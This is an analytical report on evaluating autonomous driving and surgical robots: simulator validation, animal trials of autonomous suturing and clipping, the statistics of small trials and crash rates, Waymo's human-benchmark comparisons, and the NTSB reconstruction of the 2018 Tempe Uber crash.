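With BMW's method, engineers can start from the true positions of simulated objects and add errors like those measured on the track. This is fast and needs no realistic images, but it reproduces only the kinds of error that someone has measured. Waymo runs its perception software on recorded or simulated sensor data, so unexpected errors can appear if the data are realistic enough to cause them.

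Waymo ran the same software in its simulator about ten times to measure how consistent the results were. The order of messages between programs can differ from run to run, but the collision score for a group usually changed by no more than 1.5%. This shows that the simulator's results are repeatable, but it doesn't show whether they are accurate.

To check its simulator's accuracy, Waymo repeats about 70 scenarios on a track before each launch of a driverless service. The simulator must produce at least as many collisions as the track tests. In most runs, the simulated car must also be level with or ahead of the real one at each moment, which usually means it brakes no earlier. Kusano and colleagues report that the simulator is conservative in this sense but do not publish the size of the differences between simulated and track results. Matching collision totals can also hide errors, because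 a false collision in one scenario can offset a missed one in another.

These track tests use soft mannequins of pedestrians and cyclists, which the car can hit without hurting anyone, so they are weak evidence about collisions with cars or lorries. Even if the simulator and the track agreed in all 70 tests, and the tests were a random sample, the simulator could still be wrong in up to about 4% of scenarios, or more than 500 in a library of 13,000.

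The behaviour of simulated drivers also needs to be checked against real traffic. In a 2021 study, Feng and colleagues built simulated traffic from driving records in Michigan and compared 20,000 kilometres of it with the real data. The speeds and gaps matched closely, while two standard traffic models produced unnatural patterns. The comparison favoured the new method because the researchers had the original data for their own model but not for the other two. Their traffic was also simplified, since it was based on dry motorways in daylight and every lane change took one second, whereas real drivers usually take several.

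A traffic simulation can have realistic speeds and gaps between vehicles but unrealistic crashes. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (2023) presents a learned traffic model designed to also reproduce the rates, types and severity of real crashes. Its developers point out that people may drive differently near a self-driving car. For example, drivers might cut in more often because they expect the car to give way, and a model trained only on human traffic would not reproduce this.

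### Simulators that learn from driving data

A learned world model also generates the sensor data. Developers train a network on recordings to predict what the sensors will show next, given the current scene and the car's action. If the car brakes earlier than the original driver did, the network generates the new view. In February 2026, Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, which is built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3 and generates both camera images and lidar data.

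A learned simulator may have the same blind spots as the driving software it tests, especially if both learned from the same recordings. Suppose that 1% of pedestrians look unlike any in those recordings. The detector misses 20% of these and 0.1% of the others, so its true miss rate is about 0.3%. If the simulator never generates the unusual pedestrians, the measured rate will be 0.1%, however many simulations the engineers run. The simulator might also make unusual pedestrians look more typical, and so too easy for the detector to recognise.

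Training the simulator on a wider range of material, such as general video from outside the fleet, could help it generate a person in an unfamiliar costume. But ordinary video contains no lidar data, so the simulator would still have to extrapolate how the costume reflects laser light.

Defenders can also argue that a flawed simulator can still help find failures. If the car hits a simulated pedestrian, engineers can stage the same encounter on a track with real sensors and see whether the car fails there too. This doesn't help with failures the simulator misses. To look for those, engineers need recordings that neither system has learned from, and events from the road such as the 106 that Waymo's library had missed.

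## Trials of autonomous surgery on tissue and animals

Simulation helps less in surgery than in driving, because it is hard to model how soft tissue stretches and tears. Surgical researchers therefore rely more on physical trials, which move in stages from artificial tissue to patients.

| Stage | What it adds | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Bench model | Repeatable tests on identical material | Real tissue |
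| Organ removed from an animal | Natural variation in shape and texture | Blood flow, breathing and healing |
| Live animal | Bleeding, breathing, swelling and complications after surgery | Human anatomy and disease |
| Patient | Illness, scars from earlier operations and long-term results | Enough cases to measure rare complications |

*Hey Siri! Perform a type 3 hysterectomy* compares anatomy to the road in autonomous driving and considers anatomy the main obstacle to autonomous surgery. Organs differ between patients, can resemble one another in texture, and move with breathing and bowel contractions. A removed organ keeps some of this variety but little of the movement. Tests on removed organs also can't reveal later complications such as infection, so researchers can judge the robot's work only by what they see on the bench.

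### Joining intestine with STAR

The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot, or STAR, sews two cut ends of intestine together. *Breaking Barriers in Robotic Soft Tissue Surgery* (Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial that appeared in *Science Robotics* in 2022. One robot arm holds a motorised suturing tool, and another holds a camera that follows fluorescent markers on the tissue. STAR proposes two plans with stitches about three millimetres apart, and the operator chooses one, which puts STAR at Level 3 on the surgical scale.

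The learned part of STAR is a neural network that recognises the pause between breaths, so that the needle reaches the tissue when it isn't moving. Hand-written geometric rules plan the stitches. The network was right in 91.5% of tests on synthetic colon and 90.0% of samples from live pigs, compared with 76% and 58% for a conventional image-processing method.

The team first compared STAR with four surgeons on synthetic bowel, which a motor moved back and forth to imitate breathing. Each surgeon joined one sample with hand-held instruments and one with a da Vinci robot.

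| | STAR | Surgeons, hand-held instruments | Surgeons, da Vinci |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Needle corrections per stitch | 0.17 | 1.03 | 0.44 |
| Average distance between stitches | 3.05 mm | 2.28 mm | 1.58 mm |
| Standard deviation of that distance | 0.80 mm | 1.04 mm | 0.65 mm |
| Standard deviation as a share of the average | 26% | 45% | 41% |
| Average time | 55 minutes | 51 minutes | 32 minutes |

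Saeidi and colleagues conclude that STAR spaced its stitches more consistently than the surgeons did, based on the standard deviation as a share of the average spacing. In millimetres, however, the spacing varied less for the surgeons using the da Vinci than for STAR. Those surgeons placed their stitches closer together, so the same variation in millimetres was a larger share of their average. The corrections are also not quite comparable, because a surgeon's correction meant withdrawing a needle and trying again, while STAR's meant that a human operator adjusted its position.

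STAR then operated on four live pigs, and a surgeon operated on a fifth as a control. For safety, the operator did more than in the bench tests, including fine-tuning the robot's starting position and approving each firing of the needle. STAR placed 86 stitches, of which 29 (34%) needed a manual adjustment, twice the rate on synthetic bowel. The adjustments averaged almost four millimetres. Saeidi and colleagues attribute the extra adjustments to differences in the animals' size, swollen tissue, leaking gas and tools that bent against the entry ports.

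In the control pig, the surgeon repositioned the needle for nine of 21 stitches (43%). This sample is too small to show that STAR did better. STAR was slower, taking 62 minutes compared with 26 for the control.

The researchers followed the animals for a week and then examined the joins. Healing looked similar in the two groups, but with one control animal, only a very large difference would have been noticeable. STAR's joins leaked at an average pressure of 0.69 pounds per square inch, with a standard deviation of 0.59, so some held much better than others. The trial showed that STAR could join living intestine under close supervision, but not what would have happened to the 29 stitches if nobody had adjusted them.

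### Clipping and cutting with SRT-H

Learned software has a much larger role in SRT-H, the Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested it on part of a gallbladder removal, using organs from dead pigs. The robot had to place three clips on each of two tubes, usually the duct that carries bile and the artery that supplies the gallbladder, and then cut both.

SRT-H uses two learned models. Every three seconds, the first model, a planner, processes the five latest camera images and outputs an instruction in words, such as to place the second clip. If it detects an apparent error, it outputs a correction instead, such as to move the left gripper closer. The second model converts the instruction and the images into about two seconds of movement.

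*ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the training data, which contain more than 18,000 demonstrations on 34 pig organs, or about 20 hours of recordings. Two research assistants, trained by a surgical resident, operated the robot by hand. In about 5,000 of the demonstrations, they deliberately started with an instrument in the wrong place and showed how to recover, something recordings of experts seldom include.

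SRT-H completed all 17 steps on each of eight organs it had not seen in training, and nobody had to correct its movements. It corrected itself about six times per organ, according to ZME Science. The project page for *SRT-H* shows the clip applier reaching for both tubes at once before the planner redirects it to one. The robot also handled red dye that imitated blood, although its training data contained no such images.

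The corrections are encouraging, but they also show that the robot often made mistakes. If it failed to recover from 2% of them and made six per operation, about 11% of operations would fail, yet it would still have a 38% chance of eight successes in a row. In a patient, a correction may also come too late. Missing a clip position on a removed organ delays the operation by a few seconds, but the same movement could tear a living patient's artery.

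ZME Science quotes Axel Krieger, a senior member of the team, describing the work as "really a full procedure". The experiment was narrower than that:

- People had to free the two tubes from the surrounding tissue before the robot could start. Oh, Borgioli and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Dissection in Robotic Cholecystectomy*, automated dissection separately, on pig livers outside the body.
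- People loaded the clips and changed the instruments, as a surgical nurse would.
- The organs did not bleed or breathe. In the training set-up, a third robot arm and a rack held each organ in place, and a clamp kept bile from leaking.
- The cameras on the robot's wrists were too bulky to fit through the small openings used in keyhole surgery.

Hansen and colleagues also excluded about 10% of organs from the training data because of unusual anatomy, such as an artery that crossed the duct. If the test organs were selected the same way, the eight successes provide no evidence of how the robot would perform on unusual organs. If it failed on all of them but succeeded on every other organ, its overall success rate would be about 90%.

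*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* describes a preliminary comparison in which SRT-H moved its instruments more smoothly and over a shorter distance than an expert surgeon, but took about 41% longer. The surgeon and the robot only imitated clipping and cutting, so that both could work on the same organs. The comparison did not measure the safety of the operation.

### What eight successes can prove

If a robot succeeds with probability *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of eight successes in a row is p⁸. For *p* = 0.69, this is about 5%. Eight successes in eight trials are therefore consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 69%. The lower limit of a two-sided 95% interval, which also allows for error in the other direction, is 63%.

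The same calculation gives the number of trials a stronger claim would need:

| Successes without a failure | Lowest success rate compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 4 | 47% |
| 8 | 69% |
| 30 | 90% |
| 299 | 99% |
| 2,995 | 99.9% |

After one failure, a team would need 473 trials instead of 299 to support a success rate of 99%. Rare complications are even harder to measure than failures to finish. If a complication affects one patient in ten, there is a 66% chance that none of four animals will have it.

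Repeating a test on the same organ provides less evidence than testing on a new one. *EndoRSI (2026)* tested software that steers an endoscope through pig windpipes, with seven attempts per method on each of three specimens, and then repeated the experiment on three more. If a method succeeded in all 21 attempts on the first three windpipes, and the attempts were independent, the lower confidence limit on its success rate would be 87%. But if success depends mainly on the shape of the windpipe, the effective sample size is closer to three, and the limit falls toward 37%. *EndoRSI* therefore treats the specimens as independent and the repeated attempts as technical repetitions.

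A single success in a small trial is still enough to show that something is possible. Small trials can also reveal large differences between designs. In one simulated surgical task, correcting for delays between sensors raised the number of successful lifts from three in 16 to 13 in 16, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. That experiment was part of the preparation for a trial on live rabbits.

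### A learned policy in live rabbits

Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, trained a robot to remove a rabbit's appendix. They attached sensors to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments and recorded 849 demonstrations on four live rabbits. In four other rabbits, the learned software then controlled two robot arms and the electric current that cuts tissue.

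The software completed three of the four operations, working for 15 to 34 seconds in each. In the fourth, a safeguard stopped one arm during the handover, before the software had moved anything, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the following week without visible complications. Three successes in four are compatible with a true success rate as low as 25%, although the one failure came from the conventional controller rather than the learned software.

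The surgeon had a larger role in this trial than in the SRT-H experiment. Yee and colleagues had trained a network to recognise which phase the operation had reached, but in the live animals its output matched the surgeon's assessment only 24.6% of the time. The surgeon therefore told the software when to move from one phase to the next. The cutting current flowed only if an operator had enabled it, the instrument's jaws were closed, and the software had requested it twice in a row.

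Results from earlier stages predicted the live trial poorly. The phase network had learned from images that differed from those of the endoscope used in the live operations. Training first on data from dead rabbits also made little difference once the team had all the recordings from live ones.

In tests by Yee and colleagues, the design with the lowest error on recorded data was the least safe in simulation. As they let training change more of the image network, its average error on recordings fell from 0.152 to 0.142, but the share of simulated runs in which an instrument strained dangerously against its entry point rose from 6% to 69%.

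### Humanoid robots under a surgeon's control

*In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (Liang, Thareja and colleagues, July 2026) reports two operations on live pigs that attracted attention because humanoid robots held the instruments. A robot and a human assistant removed one gallbladder, and two robots working side by side removed another. A surgeon at a console controlled the robots' surgical movements throughout, so the operations are evidence about the machines' arms and controls, not about software that decides where to cut.

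In bench tests, the instrument followed a straight line to within about 1.3 millimetres, but its typical error on a circle was about ten millimetres. Purpose-built surgical robots are accurate to about one millimetre when calibrated. The robot lagged the surgeon's hand by about 156 milliseconds, just over the 150 milliseconds considered desirable in earlier research.

*UC San Diego's Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery* quotes one of the surgeons as saying the robots are just as precise as existing surgical systems. The circle test does not support such a broad claim. The team had to recalibrate the robots several times during surgery, which made the operations much longer than usual. Two completed operations show that a skilled surgeon could work around these limits, but the result might have been different with a less attentive surgeon or a difficult bleed.

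### Robots that treat patients

Robots already perform some treatments on people without a surgeon guiding each movement. *Surgery 4.0* cites lasers that reshape the cornea and robots that mill bone for an implant. A surgeon approves the plan, and the machine carries it out as a programmed sequence. Bone is rigid, so a plan made before the operation remains accurate once the robot has located the bone. These machines are autonomous without a learned component, so a robot's level of autonomy does not indicate how much of its software is learned.

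Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, reviewed the surgical robots that the FDA cleared from 2015 to 2023. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a review from January 2026, puts about 86% of cleared robots at Level 1 and 6% at Level 3. Level 1 here includes the da Vinci, which Saeidi and colleagues place at Level 0. This difference in labels explains why *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*, another review from the same month, puts most commercial systems at Level 0. Both reviews describe much the same situation, in which the surgeon makes the movements.

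Surgeons still normally controlled surgical robots in September 2026, as Nordqvist (2026) reported in *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*. That month, Intuitive Surgical announced European clearance for force feedback on its da Vinci 5. Force feedback lets surgeons feel how hard an instrument is pressing, but they still decide where it goes.

The January review of thoracic surgery found no clinical studies of autonomous surgical AI in patients, and none of the trials described above was done in patients. In the rabbit study, learned software controlled the instruments for only 66 seconds in total. In August 2026, *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* still called STAR's trial on four pigs the most advanced preclinical example of autonomous assistance.

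Moving the camera may be a more realistic first task for learned software in patients than cutting or stitching. The review of gastrointestinal surgery describes it as a natural starting point because it relieves the surgeon of routine work without replacing their judgement. If the camera drifts away from the instruments, the surgeon could injure tissue outside the picture. But the surgeon can see the error on the screen and stop moving, which is not always possible when a needle goes astray.

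## Crash and injury rates in service

The surgical trials were far too small to measure how often rare injuries occur. Driverless cars carry passengers every day, so researchers can count their crashes and divide by exposure, the amount of use, which for cars is usually measured in miles driven.

### How far a fleet has to drive

Suppose a car has the same small chance λ of causing a death in every mile. Its chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − λ)ⁿ, which is almost exactly e^(−λn), the Poisson formula for zero events. As with a run of successful operations, claiming with 95% confidence that the rate is below λ requires this chance to be no more than 5%:

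e^(−λn) = 0.05, so n = ln(20) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

Kalra and Paddock did this calculation in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, using the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The result is 2.996 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour about 12.5 years. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would support the same claim about injuries.

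A single death would raise the requirement from 275 million miles to about 435 million, and a second would raise it to about 578 million. Demonstrating a modest improvement takes much longer, because the expected numbers of deaths are close together and both vary by chance. A common approximation for the distance is

n = λ_car × (1.645 / (λ_human − λ_car))²

If the cars cause 20% fewer deaths per mile than people do, this gives about 5 billion miles. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the cars about 43. The fleet would still have only about an even chance of passing the test, because its count could easily exceed 43. An 80% chance of passing would require about 11 billion miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites the 5 billion figure but argues that the normal distribution behind it is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes, and proposes a method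 for up to ten fatal crashes.

### Miles driven by older software

These formulas require a constant λ, but developers keep updating the software, which can change it. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases. Suppose a faulty release doubled the fleet's injury rate for 10 million miles. The fleet would have about 13 injury crashes over those miles instead of about 7, but its pooled rate over 271 million miles would rise only from 0.67 to 0.69 per million.

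Waymo replies that splitting the miles by release would leave too few crashes for firm conclusions, and that studies of emergency braking have long grouped several manufacturers' systems together. Pooling releases is a reasonable way to measure a technology's average effect, but it gives much weaker evidence about the release now on the road.

A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, an email discussion among safety engineers, suggests first testing a claim under the assumption most favourable to it, that nothing has changed and every past mile counts. If there is too little evidence even then, the claim is overoptimistic. The contributor also objects that Kalra and Paddock ignore what engineers knew before the car entered service.

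Suppose earlier tests made engineers 80% sure that a car's fatality rate was half the human rate and 20% sure that it was twice the human rate. After 100 million miles without a death, they could be 95% sure of the lower rate. Starting from 50%, they would reach only 84%. Prior evidence can therefore reduce the distance a fleet needs to drive, but the conclusion then depends partly on how good that evidence was.

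### Waymo's record through June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with those expected from average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Reduction (95% interval) |
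|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 | 82% (77–85%) |

The crash counts are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals allow for chance variation in Waymo's crashes but treat the human benchmark as exact. A count of three serious-injury crashes is consistent with a long-run average of 0.6 to 8.8 over this distance. Waymo classifies a crash as "unknown" if it cannot obtain the police report in time, so the count could rise. Three more serious-injury crashes would lower the reduction to 90%.

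The results for injury crashes differ widely by type:

| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at junctions | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Secondary crash, after an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | 59% |
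| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Front-to-rear crashes make up 17% of the total for human drivers but almost half of Waymo's. The reduction in these crashes is about 36–58% (95% interval), well below the reduction for all injury crashes.

The main reason seems to be that other drivers run into Waymo's cars. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, although this figure is based on only two such crashes. Other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than human-driven ones, with an interval from 65% less often to 3% more often.

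A self-driving car has little control over an inattentive driver behind it, but braking abruptly can make a rear-end crash more likely. Jang (2026) examined this possibility in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, using federal reports from several operators. In the more severe rear-end crashes, 52% of the driverless cars were stationary at impact, compared with 65% of human-driven vehicles. Jang found no sign in these figures that the cars' driving style made collisions more likely. This is only mildly reassuring, because a car that brakes too sharply may still be moving when the vehicle behind hits it.

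### Building the human benchmark

Waymo starts with police crash records and government estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways, since its own freeway mileage is still small. The 82% reduction therefore applies only to surface streets. It is also not evidence about driving in snow, which is rare in all five areas.

The benchmark counts crashed vehicles, not crashes. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then collide. There has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one in 100 miles. A fleet's crash rate is like the second figure, because it includes only the fleet's own miles. In 2022, US drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a fleet's rate with the lower figure would make the fleet look much worse than it was.

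Waymo then weights the benchmark by location. Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles in a city centre and two in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving in the centre. Their average is 2.8. If a robotaxi fleet does 70% of its driving in the centre, the matching benchmark is 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.8. Waymo does not adjust for time of day, because the official mileage figures are annual averages.

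The last adjustment accounts for injury crashes missing from police records, which the US road safety agency estimates at 32% of all injury crashes. Waymo therefore divides the number of police-reported injury crashes by 0.68. Without this adjustment, the benchmark falls from 3.77 to 2.56 crashes per million miles, and the reduction falls from 82% to 74% (interval about 70–77%). The adjustment matters more for front-to-rear crashes, where omitting it lowers the reduction from 48% to 23% (interval roughly 6–39%).

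Some adjustment is reasonable, because operators must report every alleged injury while human drivers often settle minor ones privately. But the 32% is a national estimate, and under-reporting probably varies between cities and types of crash. Waymo's results for serious injuries and airbag deployments do not use this adjustment.

### A comparison by insurers' researchers

To address the reporting problem, Teoh and colleagues removed minor crashes from Waymo's figures rather than adjusting the human figures. Three researchers read operators' accounts of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They ignored the cost of the sensors and which company operated the car, and counted "maybe" as "yes".

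After exclusions, 64 Waymo crashes remained in about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than human drivers' (interval 60–75%), and its injury crash rate was 81% lower. The overall reduction was only 35% in San Francisco. Waymo's rate was 3% higher in Austin, but both this result and a 19% higher rate of crashes with cyclists come from very small samples.

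Teoh and colleagues put human injury crashes at 1.49 per million miles, while Waymo's human benchmark is 2.56 even before the adjustment for under-reporting. The gap probably exists largely because Teoh and colleagues used averages for whole urban areas, while Waymo gives more weight to the streets where it drives most. The harshest available comparison uses the lower human figure and counts all of Waymo's injury crashes, including minor ones that nobody would report to the police. Waymo's own rate is then 0.67, which is still 55% below the human figure, although the periods and areas do not match exactly.

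### Who should count as the human driver

An average human benchmark includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. It is the right comparison for estimating what happens when robotaxis replace ordinary driving, but it is of little use for comparing them with a careful driver. Nobody records how many miles careful drivers cover, so a direct comparison is impossible. As a rough check, if human drivers had half as many injury crashes over the same mileage, Waymo's rate would still be 64% lower than theirs, or 47% lower without the under-reporting adjustment.

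The cars also differ, because Waymo's are fairly new and new cars have better safety equipment than old ones. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles*, a study by the reinsurer Swiss Re with Waymo, addressed this using third-party liability claims, in which other people seek compensation from the driver's insurer. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes the study as covering 25.3 million miles in four cities.

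| Type of claim | Reduction against all drivers | Reduction against drivers of 2018–2021 models |
|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 88% | 86% |
| Bodily injury | 92% | 90% |

The small differences between the columns suggest that newer vehicles explain little of Waymo's advantage. Insurance data can also include crashes that nobody reported to the police. But liability claims tend to reflect blame, so they largely leave out crashes in which someone else hit the Waymo car. They are better evidence about crashes the software caused than about everyone's risk of injury.

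### Objections to the comparison

Quartz, summarising coverage in the *Los Angeles Times* in July 2026, reported calls for more independent evaluation because much of the evidence comes from Waymo or its partners. However, Waymo's methods have appeared in peer-reviewed papers, its crash counts come from mandatory federal reports, and anyone can download its mileage by location and the report numbers behind each result. The insurers' institute reached a similar conclusion with a different method.

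Even with these safeguards, the evidence is not fully independent, because Waymo supplies the mileage and operators write the accounts of their own crashes. Jang used a language model to classify those accounts and compared the results with the coded fields for where the vehicles touched. In 26 crashes, the contact areas indicated that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model reached that conclusion from the written account in only seven of them. Researchers who rely on the written accounts could therefore repeat the operator's view of what happened.

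Researchers have also agreed on a checklist for such studies, called RAVE (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation). *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) explains that RAVE requires crash and exposure data to match in geography, road type and operating conditions. RAVE also recommends using crashes per mile rather than miles per crash. A gain of 250,000 miles per crash halves the crash rate if the starting point is 250,000, but cuts it by only a quarter if the starting point is 750,000. Scanlon led the work on both the checklist and Waymo's benchmarks, so following the checklist suggests careful method but not independent review.

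Waymo's 64 crashes in 50 million miles are enough to detect a reduction of two thirds from the human crash rate, and the 222 billion human miles add almost no uncertainty to the comparison. Jalopnik's *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* questions whether the two mileages can be compared, but their difference in size is a weak objection.

The small number of fatal crashes is a more serious limit. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles they studied. Human drivers in the same areas would have been involved in about 1.1 fatal crashes over that distance, so a fleet that was no safer would still have had a 33% chance of having none.

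Empty cars complicate the injury figures because crashes involving them expose fewer people to injury. In Teoh and colleagues' sample, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty. Jang found that, above a severity threshold, someone was injured in 28% of crashes involving driverless cars and 66% of crashes involving human drivers. The share was 44% for occupied driverless cars, so occupancy accounted for about 42% of the gap. But empty cars cannot explain most of Waymo's overall reduction, since airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes with airbag deployments also fell by 82%.

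A low average injury rate can also hide a higher risk to some people. Suppose a fleet cuts injuries in a city from 100 to 30, but injuries near schools rise from two to ten. Children walking to school would be in more danger even though most people would be safer. Another contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* cites such transfers of risk and negligent driving as reasons why a net crash rate is an incomplete measure of safety.

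Crash rates also omit danger that doesn't end in a crash, such as when a car drives into a closed lane and leaves it without hitting anything. Waymo's comparison includes a crash only if something touched the Waymo car, so it excludes a crash in which a stopped Waymo car makes two other vehicles swerve into each other. The records for human drivers have the same gap, so the comparison is consistent but omits this kind of harm on both sides.

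### What other operators disclose

The federal Standing General Order requires US operators of automated cars to report crashes, but no national rule requires them to report mileage. According to Jalopnik, Tesla and Zoox are among the companies that do not share theirs. Teoh and colleagues identified ten Zoox crashes that might have led to a police report, including crashes with a human supervisor on board. Without Zoox's mileage, nobody outside the company can tell whether this is a higher or lower rate than that of human drivers. Ten crashes would be a much higher rate over one million miles, but a much lower one over ten million.

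The order applies only in the United States, so it does not cover crashes in China, where companies such as Baidu run robotaxi services. Comparing these services with Waymo's would require crash reports and driverless mileage from the same Chinese cities, and a benchmark for local drivers. Total distance driven or the number of completed rides would not be enough on its own.

Researchers can still compare the mix of crash types without mileage data. Jang compared them using 828 incidents from 2021 to 2024, covering every operator that filed reports. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. Single-vehicle crashes also made up a smaller share. These results fit Waymo's figures, but a small share does not prove a low rate. If an operator's rear-end crashes tripled, its share of single-vehicle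 crashes would fall even if the number of single-vehicle crashes stayed the same.

Crash reports are hard to compare between operators. For a car with nobody on board, Waymo enters "none" as the type of driver, while Cruise used to enter a remote operator. Selecting only reports marked "none" gives 456 crashes, 455 of them Waymo's. Whether a vehicle was towed is also a poor measure of severity. In the full data, only the automated car was towed in 791 crashes and the other vehicle in 159, probably because operators tow any car that cannot resume driving itself.

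In June 2025, new rules raised the damage threshold for reporting. This brought the data closer to police records, but simple counts from before and after that date can't be compared. Teoh and colleagues want the government to require monthly mileage by location, with driverless and supervised operation reported separately. They also recommend one main record per crash and limits on how much of the description a company can withhold. With those changes, researchers could calculate rates for every operator without reading hundreds of narratives.

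### The missing denominator in surgery

Researchers can use the number of operations as the denominator when calculating rates for robotic surgery as a whole. A randomised trial can assign patients to robotic or conventional surgery and compare complications, blood loss, time in hospital or deaths. Registries record similar results in routine care and can include far more patients, but surgeons may choose the robot for healthier people or simpler operations, which would make it look safer than it is.

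A trial of robotic surgery does not isolate the effect of a learned component, because it compares complete ways of operating, including the instruments, the surgeon's experience and the care afterwards. If the robot group does better, the cause might be steadier instruments or smaller incisions. Adverse event reports cannot show the component's effect either, because they do not count the uses that went well.

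Suppose a hospital group performs 10,000 robotic operations with a complication rate of 5%. Surgeons use a learned stitching function in 1,000 of them, and it raises the rate in those operations to 7%. The group's registry would show 520 complications instead of 500, well within ordinary variation. If the registry also recorded which operations used the function, analysts would see 70 complications where they expected 50. A difference that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

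The basic denominator for injury rates should be the number of operations in which the learned function was active. For a stitching robot, the number of stitches would be useful too. If one stitch in 10,000 injures a vessel and an operation takes 20 stitches, the function injures a vessel in about one operation in 500. Showing that a complication rate is below one in 1,000 requires about 3,000 uses without a complication. If surgeons use the function in only 5% of robotic operations, a registry would have to cover about 60,000 of those operations to collect that many uses.

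Each use would need a record of the software version, the times when the function was on, what it proposed or did, and whether the surgeon changed or stopped it. Analysts would have to link this record to the patient's condition before surgery and to complications in the following weeks. They would also need comparable operations in which a surgeon did the same step by hand, ideally from a trial that assigned the function at random. Without random assignment, surgeons might use the function mainly in easy cases, which would make it look safer than it is.

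## Investigations of single accidents and recalls

To find out why a particular accident happened, which a crash rate doesn't explain, investigators reconstruct what the machine detected, what it did next and what the people nearby were doing. This can show which assumption or safeguard failed, and whether there was earlier evidence of the weakness.

### Tempe, 2018

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software at about 45 miles an hour, with a test operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents without assigning blame. Its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from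 the car's data.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Steady braking needed to stop in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | 1.8 m/s² |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | 2.0 m/s² |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | 2.5 m/s² |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and moving along the next lane | 2.8 to 3.9 m/s² |
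| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane | 4.0 m/s² |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | 6.8 m/s² |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | 8.4 m/s² |

The last column follows from the recorded speeds and distances, and ignores any delay in the brakes.

The software predicted an object's path from its recent positions and a goal typical of its class, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle or bicycle in traffic. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. Movement can't be calculated from a single position, so the software repeatedly treated a woman walking across the road as stationary. When a class lasted long enough for the software to record several new positions, it combined them with the wrong goal and predicted that she would travel along the next lane.

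Classifying her as a pedestrian would have solved only part of the problem, because the software assigned pedestrians a goal of crossing only when they were near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could predict a crossing only from a pedestrian's measured movement, and only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

The software did not determine that she was in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact. By then, stopping in time required braking harder than the software's limit of 7 m/s². Uber had also programmed a one-second pause before any emergency braking, because false alarms could cause violent manoeuvres. After the pause, the car still could not stop in time, and the software was not designed to brake hard only to reduce the force of an impact. It sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown, and the car hit her at 39 miles an hour.

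Even if the software had braked at once instead of pausing, the impact speed would still have been 30 to 35 miles an hour by a rough calculation, because the software could increase its braking by only 5 m/s² each second. With the faster increase that Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been a little over 20 miles an hour. The best chance to avoid the crash came several seconds earlier, when braking at 2 m/s² would have stopped the car comfortably.

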